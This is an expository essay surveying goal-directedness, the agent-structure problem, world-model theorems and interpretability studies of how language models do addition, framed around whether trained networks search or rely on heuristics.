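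Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A message that describes the bars and then lists the exceptions can be shorter. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description. If noise flips each dot with a probability of 1%, the most efficient code needs about 73 bits on average for the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730. At 50% it needs all 900, so describing the bars as well makes the message longer than the dot-by-dot version.

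A goal can summarise behaviour in the same way. "She is stocking her nest" replaces a long list of a wasp's movements, with the repeated visits added as exceptions. Some descriptions only appear short. Dennett points out that one could name a picture "F", but that a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, calling whatever a falling leaf does its "goal" doesn't shorten the description of its movements. Researchers have since developed numerical measures of goal-directedness that also rely on how well a goal predicts behaviour.

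Dennett argues that such patterns are real, but his argument doesn't establish what produces them. Suppose two robots deliver post between the 40 rooms of a building. One has a map and plans each trip. The other looks up its next turn in a table with 1,560 rows, one for each combination of current room and destination. They take identical routes, and "it is heading for the room on the label" describes both equally well. If someone locks a door, the planner marks it on its map and finds a way round, while the other robot keeps returning to the locked door. Its programmers could add rows for every combination of locked and unlocked doors, but with 50 doors there are $2^{50}$ combinations, so the table would need about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ rows.

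The robots behaved the same only in the conditions that someone had tested. A stricter test of whether a pattern is real could also consider the mechanism. Millhouse (2021) proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, and argues that if the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. For the planner, such a program could read the destination and the state of the doors from the map. For Block's machine, the program would have to translate places in a table into Aunt Bertha's beliefs, and might have to be almost as complicated as she is.

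### The agent-structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, though he did not think the question was well specified. He suggested roughly defining an agent-like architecture as one that has a world model and a goal, and that searches possible outputs for one that leads to the goal according to the model.

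Garrabrant said that a giant lookup table, though it looks like an obvious counterexample, does not directly refute the idea, because perhaps only an agent could have found the right entries. The longer version of his conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. In discussion he was inclined to count evolution, so the wasp's ancestors could have done the searching that she does not do.

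This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for trained networks. Gradient descent searches for parameters that score well, and it is part of every such network's causal history. If that search is enough to satisfy the conjecture, the conjecture implies nothing about whether the finished network itself searches.

John Wentworth's 2022 version concerns what is inside the system. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Wentworth wanted a proof that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, the system becomes larger or more powerful. By a search process he meant a largely separate component that takes in a problem and returns a plan, not necessarily by trying every option. He ruled out theorems that show only that a system behaves as if it had these components.

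A commenter on his post doubted that the components would always be separate, and sketched an algorithm that improves a plan by testing it on samples of possible world models, without storing one best model. The algorithm would generally need more computation. Although it searches, someone who examined its code might find nothing that looked like a world model.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to work out what form a theorem would take. The approach is to take a class of policies and a class of environments, run every policy in every environment, and discard the policies that perform badly. Lookup tables may survive this filter, so the approach also discards every policy whose description is too long. A table needs a row for each sequence of observations, so with two possible observations at each step, it needs more than two trillion rows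 to cover 40 steps.

The hope is to find a function $f$ such that every remaining policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$A(\pi) \geq f(p, t, \ell),$$

where $A$ is the degree of agent structure, $p$ the required performance, $t$ the running time and $\ell$ the limit on description length. Altair does not yet call this a conjecture, because most of the terms, including $A$, lack definitions. He would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof.

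The limit on length rules out lookup tables, but not every bag of heuristics. Altair gives the example of following the left-hand wall, a one-line rule that solves every maze without loops. He therefore wants a diverse class of environments, in which such rules would fail. It is still unknown whether every short policy that succeeds in a diverse class must search.

### General agents and world models

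In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a result about one component of this architecture, the world model. The term has many uses, from learned simulators to models that generate video (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens, Abel and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

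They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and does not act at random. Someone gives it goals, each of which may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfies

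$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a faulty door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent can press a left-hand button and then try to have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and try to have it open more than $k$ times. If it always chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, it presses the right-hand button for every $k$ up to 29 and the left-hand one from 30 onwards. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the door's probability, even though the agent never reported it.

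With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an estimate of the door's probability to within 0.07 when $n = 101$ and to within 0.007 when $n = 10{,}001$. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. The guarantee is weaker in relative terms for rare events, so the agent may know little about them.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

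The result recovers facts about how the environment works, so it is stronger than the good regulator theorem, which even a regulator with a constant response can satisfy. It applies only to agents that can pursue many goals over several steps, which excludes a thermostat with one fixed task. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal even if its policy gives no information about the probabilities.

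However, Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem holds for any architecture, so it also covers a lookup table with a suitable entry for every goal and history. An outsider could work out the door's probability from the table's entries, even though the machine only retrieves them and does no search. By Wentworth's standard, the theorem would not solve the agent-structure problem.

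*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. In the proof for partly hidden environments, an optimal policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. This works because the goals have no deadline, so random movement eventually produces the required number of attempts. The first choice reveals the environment's probabilities, although the policy never plans a route. Researchers who recovered a world model from a network this way would still have to examine its internal computation to find out whether it searches.

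## A mouse looking for cheese: can goal-directedness be measured in degrees?

A mouse stands in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse moves left or right. If it goes to the cheese ten times out of ten, most people would say that it wants the cheese. If it goes eight times out of ten, they might say the same with less confidence. *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which we can explain or predict a system's behaviour by supposing that the behaviour serves a given goal. Several research groups have tried to express it as a number, starting from Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

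Such a number would give a scale to the sceptic's fallback claim, that a network optimizes less the more it relies on heuristics.

### Agents and devices

An early proposal compares two ways of describing the same record of behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a device if the description states directly which output follows which input. They call it an agent if the description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ the probability that the device hypotheses give to them. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

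$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

$M_g$ and $M_d$ are averages over many specific goals or devices, so a family of hypotheses that could fit almost anything gives little probability to any particular record.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one particular balloon but may make mistakes. Under each device hypothesis, its next move depends only on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are four possible moves and six kinds of cell, so a device has at most 24 rules and is in effect a small bag of heuristics.

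When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device hypotheses by more than 250 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent hypotheses by about 940 to one. They favored the agent hypotheses by about 98,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was unlikely without a goal. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. A triangle that moved at random was also classified as a device, with 92% probability, though neither family of hypotheses predicted its movements well.

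In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. It was classified as an agent if the hypotheses included agents that occasionally change goals, and as a device otherwise, so the result depends on which hypotheses the observer thought to include.

This test does not show whether a system is a bag of heuristics or an optimizer, because it does not examine the system's mechanism. The triangle contained neither rules nor a planner, since the experimenters supplied its moves. Orseau and colleagues also give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without the program's tree search. The network only reacts to the current position, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its parameters. They place the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room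 near the set temperature" are about equally short.

A device description can even contain a planner. If the observer judges programs only by their length, any agent can count as a device by adding a fixed amount of code that works out the best action for a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take long to run, which makes it harder for an agent to count as a device in this way.

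### From a goal to a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal hypothesis with chance instead of with a set of devices. It measures how much better an observer can predict the mouse's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, than by assuming that it chooses uniformly at random.

To answer it, they need to know how a mouse with the goal but imperfect skill would behave. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time might do so equally often on both sides, or it might always succeed on the right and succeed 60% of the time on the left. The goal gives no reason to expect the lopsided pattern. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the principle of maximum entropy: among all policies with the same average utility, assume the most random one. If $U(d,s)$ is the utility of move $d$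 when the cheese is on side $s$, maximising the entropy under this constraint gives

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ every move is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best move becomes almost certain. The score of an actual policy $\pi$, which MacDermott and colleagues call its maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses whichever $\beta$ predicts it best. With $n$ possible moves it is

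$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits. The paper uses natural logarithms, so one of its units is about 1.44 bits. In a task with several moves, the predictions also take into account the utility that later moves can bring, and the total score is the sum of the moves' scores.

For the mouse, let the utility be $+1$ with the cheese and $-1$ without it. The model then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability $q = e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$. If the mouse really moves towards it with probability $p$, its score is

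$$\max_q \left[\,1 + p\log_2 q + (1-p)\log_2(1-q)\,\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = p$, so the best prediction matches the mouse's actual rate of success. A mouse that always takes the cheese side scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two moves. One that takes it 80% of the time scores $1 - 0.26 - 0.46 \approx 0.28$ bits, with $\beta = \ln 2$, and one that picks at random scores 0.

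These scores measure evidence. After 20 trials, the perfect mouse's choices are about a million times ($2^{20}$) as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under chance. For the 80% mouse, the ratio is typically about 47.

A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it is as unlikely to do that by accident as to find the cheese every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. It finds the cheese only half the time, so no value of $\beta$ predicts its moves better than chance. The score depends on the goal as well as the system, so the same mouse scores 1 bit for the goal of being on the left.

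*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require specifying a goal. It compares two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a goal at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other is to pick a policy at random. A policy rates as more goal-directed the likelier it is to come from the first method relative to the second. In small artificial environments, policies that rated higher tended to avoid staying in one place and to reach more states.

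### Why a planner and a table tie

Suppose one mouse imagines each move, checks which would end at the cheese, and takes that one. Another has two stored rules: if the smell comes from the left, go left, and if it comes from the right, go right. Only the policy $\pi$ enters the formula for the score, and the two mice have the same policy:

$$\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{left}) = \pi(\text{right} \mid \text{right}) = 1.$$

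Both score exactly 1 bit. If a muscle twitch sends each the wrong way one time in five, both score 0.28 bits. More trials would make the estimates more precise but would not distinguish the two.

MacDermott and colleagues intended this to measure behaviour, and accept that methods that examine a network's mechanism could have advantages over it. The tie matters to the sceptic's argument because it means that a high score is not evidence of search.

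### Objections to behavioural measures

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) varies the mouse example in several ways to show where the definition fails. The first variation removes the cheese. No strategy is then better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The formula gives every mouse a score of 0, including a hungry one that would run to any cheese it smelled. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this but point out that 0 is also the highest score available here, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. The case shows that a mouse can score 0 and still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides.

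The paper then replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how the observer models the situation. If the model includes only where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores 0 because its moves make no difference. If the model also includes the route and allows any preference among routes, a mouse that always falls in from the left gets the maximum score.

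They also imagine a stone in place of the mouse. It cannot move, so no behaviour could reveal what it "wants". Nobody worries about stones, but the same difficulty affects systems with some ability. An 80% mouse may have a poor nose or little interest in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures for mixing these up, and propose

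$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the system's average performance, $R_0$ is that of random choice, and $R_{\max}$ is the best that a system with the same capabilities could do. The 80% mouse has an average utility of 0.6, against 0 for random choice. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, it could not do better, and its score is 1. If its nose is perfect, its score is 0.6. (The stone gives zero divided by zero.)

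Everitt and colleagues applied this measure to language models in March and April 2025. Most models could estimate the height of a toy block fairly well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. By this measure, most were not using all their capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated $R_{\max}$ from separate tests of each subtask, so the result assumes that those tests cover the abilities the larger task needs.

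It is harder to determine how specific the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat today, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. If every trial used cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" both score 1 bit. A trial with brie would distinguish them, but there would always be other conditions that nobody has tested.

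MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on the best policies for a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 in the paper's units, because many more policies do well at an easy goal. But a search over other possible goals found one that scored about 35 in both cases. The agent was still heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the intended one. The measure can therefore distinguish between a broader and a narrower description of the goal only when the two lead to different behaviour in the trials.

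The last variation puts two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and see which way the other moves, and both decide at the same time. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the method does not allow. Game theory can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection is mainly about computation, and they say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. The objection still matters in practice because many AI systems work among people and other AI systems that react to them.

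Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. For related reasons, they doubt that goals can be read from a network's internal states. They recommend instead using realistic simulations to watch how behaviour develops, without first deciding what the goals are.

### What a relative measure is good for

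A measure that depends on a model can still yield accurate predictions. An observer could estimate $\beta$ from a mouse's first hundred trials and use it to predict the next hundred. For the 80% mouse, predicting the cheese side each time will be right in about four trials out of five, provided that the mouse and the grid stay the same. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

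In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers the worry that goals are only interpretations by saying that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. The measure is relative to the candidate goals the observer has listed. Clark also notes that a good score shows that some utility function fits the behaviour well, but not that this function is the agent's own.

Goal-directedness is therefore objective only in the sense that observers who agree on the variables and the candidate goals will all calculate the same score. They can't tell from the mouse's behaviour which variables to choose, and a bad choice can make the score worthless. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of scoring a system on goals about its own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because the goal can be to do whatever the policy does. Scoring a language model on goals about the text it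 writes would reveal little for the same reason.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from goals to agency as a whole. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in the light of that goal. For each of these conditions, they argue, an observer has to make a choice before the question has an answer:

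- A person's walking stick may count as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
- A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, unless the observer has some principle for excluding such goals.
- A fixed policy adapts in the sense that different inputs produce different outputs, but not in the sense that its response to a given input ever changes.

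They call such a set of choices a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also call the choices arbitrary. That seems too strong, because they suggest that predictive power could guide the choices. For example, attributing a wish for recognition to the rock does not help anyone predict where it will roll.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process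 passes. Similarly, many trained systems would behave differently only after retraining, so the paper counts the training process as part of the agent. The sceptic's argument is about the finished network, so it needs a boundary that excludes the training process.

### Prediction, range and search

"More goal-directed" can mean that a goal predicts a system's behaviour better, that it does so in more situations, or that the system does more internal search. Writers often treat these as the same thing. MacDermott and colleagues' score measures only how well the goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system meets, and they warn that it can change when those situations change. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

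Range has to be tested separately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on a grid like the mouse's. The model was given the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The share of optimal moves fell as the grid got larger and contained more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

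When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. "It is trying to reach the goal square" therefore predicts this model's behaviour well across rotations and reflections, but less well on large grids or near a useless key. Accuracy may fall on large grids because the model's ability is limited, not because it pursues the goal less strongly, as Arghal and colleagues point out about such tests in general. The moves towards the useless key are harder to explain that way, because a grid with no door to open is an easier task.

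Prediction, range and search can also come apart completely. Imagine four mice that start with the two-way choice and then move on to mazes:

| Mouse | Score for "get the cheese" in the two-way choice | Where else it gets the cheese | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has two stored rules, one for each side | 1 bit | nowhere, except by luck | none |
| Turns towards the stronger smell | 1 bit | many mazes, if the smell spreads along the passages | none |
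| Smells where the cheese is and plans a route | 1 bit | any maze small enough for it to search | much |
| Has no sense of smell and plans a route to a guessed position | 0 bits | nowhere, except by luck | much |

A network that relies more on heuristics plausibly optimizes less if optimization is measured by internal search. This does not hold if it is measured by prediction or range, because the mouse that follows the smell relies on a single heuristic and still reaches the cheese in many mazes. So a low degree of search is not enough to make a system safe, as Demski also argued.

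A mouse can find cheese in a wide range of mazes without search by following the smell. A sceptic can answer that covering such a range without search takes a lot of resources, but that is true of lookup tables, whereas following a smell is a single rule that also covers mazes nobody has built yet. The rule works because the air has already carried information about the route to the mouse. In mazes where the smell passes straight through the walls, the same mouse would get stuck in dead ends.

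## Addition in language models: what a finding of "a bag of heuristics" rules out

A behavioural score cannot distinguish a planner from a set of stored rules, so researchers have to examine the computation itself. Arithmetic suits this work because each problem has one right answer and several known ways to reach it. A language model could have memorised the sums in its training data, or it could have learned a general method such as column addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) looked for both in four language models and found neither. They concluded that the models instead use a "bag of heuristics", so a sceptic can cite the study as evidence for the first premise.

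### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and a block of simple units called neurons then transforms the information at each position. The study focuses on Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The model had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token, so it had to produce each answer in one forward pass through the layers.

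Nikankin and colleagues used *activation patching* to find which components matter. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output for an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the swap made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered for the answer. They repeated this for every component to find a *circuit*, a subset of the model that does the task. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average output, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

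They then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers. One neuron is active on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another responds when the answer ends in 8. A third responds when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50. The problem 226 − 68 activates all three. The first two directly raise the scores of certain answers, while neurons like the third, which respond to only one of the numbers, often pass information to later layers. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

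A neuron can respond to a pattern without contributing to the answer. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. They compared 100 problems that fit the pattern with 100 that did not, using only problems that the model normally solves. The table shows the average accuracy afterwards:

| Operation | Problems that fit the pattern | Other problems |
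|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The damage is greater where the pattern applies, as the hypothesis predicts, but the model still solves more than half of those problems. This is partly because some neurons do not respond to every problem that fits their pattern, and partly because several unrelated rules support each answer. In a second experiment, the neurons to switch off were selected separately for each problem. Switching off neurons from all the patterns a problem fits reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from patterns it does not fit. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the patterns each problem fits brought accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training examined.

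### How two rules can add 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the sum and another computes its last digit.

Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. The other path stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the only one of the ten that ends in 5 is 95. The model never carries a one from the units to the tens, because the rough size of the sum already includes it.

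Neither rule has to be decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that one neuron adds 3 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and another adds 3 to every number ending in 5. The model picks each number with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Of the 199 possible sums of two numbers below 100, one fits both patterns, 28 fit only one and 170 fit neither, so

$$P(95) = \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + 28e^{3} + 170} \approx 0.36.$$

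With two such neurons for each pattern, the probability of 95 rises to 0.93. Switching off one of the last-digit neurons then lowers it to 0.66, but 95 is still the most likely answer. The combination of rules is "unordered" in the sense that the scores can be added in any order with the same result.

The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing the model's internal signals for single digits in 36 + 59. When they suppressed the signal for the 6, the model answered 98. The rough path had kept the sum in the nineties, and the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the signal for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the match with 9 + 9 may be partly luck.

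We could not necessarily identify this method from the model's mistakes. If the rough path were off and gave 83 to 92, the answer would be 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. Asking the model doesn't help either. Anthropic reports that Claude describes carrying the one.

### What the arithmetic study leaves open

Nikankin and colleagues reject two alternatives to the bag of heuristics, a single robust algorithm and memorised answers. Neither involves search, and the study did not test whether the models pursue goals. A child who adds in columns, for example, follows fixed steps and does not propose several answers and score them against an objective. Finding column addition in Llama3-8B would therefore not have been evidence that the model is a mesa-optimizer.

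In their final step, these models score every possible token and then pick one with a high score. The scores come straight from the rules, without the model generating an answer and then evaluating how well it serves some objective. This step does look a little like search, but an image classifier scores its labels in the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues did not generally count classifiers as optimizers.

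A system that does search could also use these rules to add, much as AlphaZero uses learned heuristics within its tree search. So the finding would be evidence against an optimizer only if the rules did something an optimizer would do by search, and addition doesn't fit that description. The study also gave the models only one forward pass. A model that writes out its working can follow column addition, whatever rules produce each token.

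The study is good evidence for the first premise in the case of arithmetic, but it falls far short of showing that the premise holds for everything a network does. Nikankin and colleagues suggest only that the finding could apply to other reasoning tasks. They also acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, from patterns that people can recognise, and that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

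### Addition by rotation

Researchers also disagree about whether the models lack a single algorithm for addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. They propose that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

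In their account, a model represents a number $a$ by its position on a straight line and on four circles. The circles have periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which means that a number returns to the same point after that many steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. It has nine components: $a$ itself, and for each period

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right).$$

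To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, after removing full turns, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195, and so on |

The circle with period 100 would almost be enough, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart. An error of up to 17 degrees either way on the period-100 circle leaves nine or ten candidates, and the position on the period-10 circle is enough to tell which one is right. Together, the circles give the same information as in the worked sum, a rough size and an exact last digit.

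Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then restored the model's internal state for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Restoring only a helix fitted to that state raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the final position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn that helix into an answer.

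Kantamneni and Tegmark do not know how the model carries out the middle step, building the helix for the sum. They suspect that it uses identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but they could not isolate that calculation. They add that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model combines, and that the helix for the sum has less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

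### One computation or two?

Much of the evidence for the two accounts fits together. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 also responds to one position on the circle with period 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as waves with the four periods, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. So the two accounts can describe the same neuron at different levels, as a heuristic because of what activates it and as part of the clock because of the inputs it receives. The match is imperfect because some of the signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, have no natural description in terms of circles.

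A factual disagreement remains about whether the rules work independently. If they do, each rule maps the two numbers to a set of favoured answers on its own. According to the Clock account, the model first computes one shared quantity, the helix for the sum, and the later neurons all read from it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some intermediate step. Suppose a neuron's input is $u(a) + v(b) + c$, with separate contributions from the two numbers, and it is active when this input is positive. A neuron that detects sums of 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

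$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)],$$

so the neuron must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No single step of this kind can detect a sum in general. The model needs at least one earlier step, so "unordered" can describe how the final scores combine but not the whole computation.

That earlier step might use trigonometry or a stored table with entries like the one for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These rival mechanisms could fail differently. A table could have a wrong entry for 6 + 9 and a correct one for 6 + 8, whereas a trigonometric identity should work about equally well for every pair of digits. Apart from this step, the evidence seems to fit one computation described in two ways, neither of which includes a search.

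### Could everything be heuristics?

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a much broader claim. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data. In its model, each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The "heuristics hypothesis" is that this is a useful model of all neural network computation. The post also proposes, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

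This hypothesis does not support the sceptic. The author says that language models may search or plan, and suggests thinking of heuristics as carrying out the search. The author also accepts that any high-level behaviour could emerge from heuristics as systems advance. Someone could therefore believe that trained networks consist entirely of heuristics and still expect some of them to be mesa-optimizers.

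The author admits that some versions of the hypothesis cannot be falsified, because anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag may be infinitely large. Even a single neuron, which adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total, comes close to the definition of a heuristic. A network that ran minimax would also count as a bag of heuristics if each of its steps were simple enough. The author replies that the hypothesis makes a more testable claim, that people will be able to understand the breakdown. One commenter objected that this doesn't follow from the parts being simple, since a computer as a whole is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand.

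An argument about ciphers in the same discussion shows how hard it can be to find evidence against the hypothesis. A commenter cited tests in which GPT-4 decoded messages where every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did well when the shift was 13 places, the most common version, but it also did better on short shifts than on long ones. The commenter took the second result as a sign of a general procedure. The author answered that the model might have rules that each move a letter one place, and might be able to chain only a limited number of them. That explanation came after the result, but it does predict that researchers should be able to find separate rules inside the network that turn a into b, b into c, and so on.

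Another commenter proposed making the whole hypothesis testable by limiting what counts as a heuristic. For example, each one might:

- depend on fewer than five heuristics below it and influence fewer than five above it
- take in and pass on no more than 30 bits of information
- have fewer than five different uses across all the data.

The author agreed that such limits would give a stronger hypothesis, but preferred to do more experiments before committing to any.

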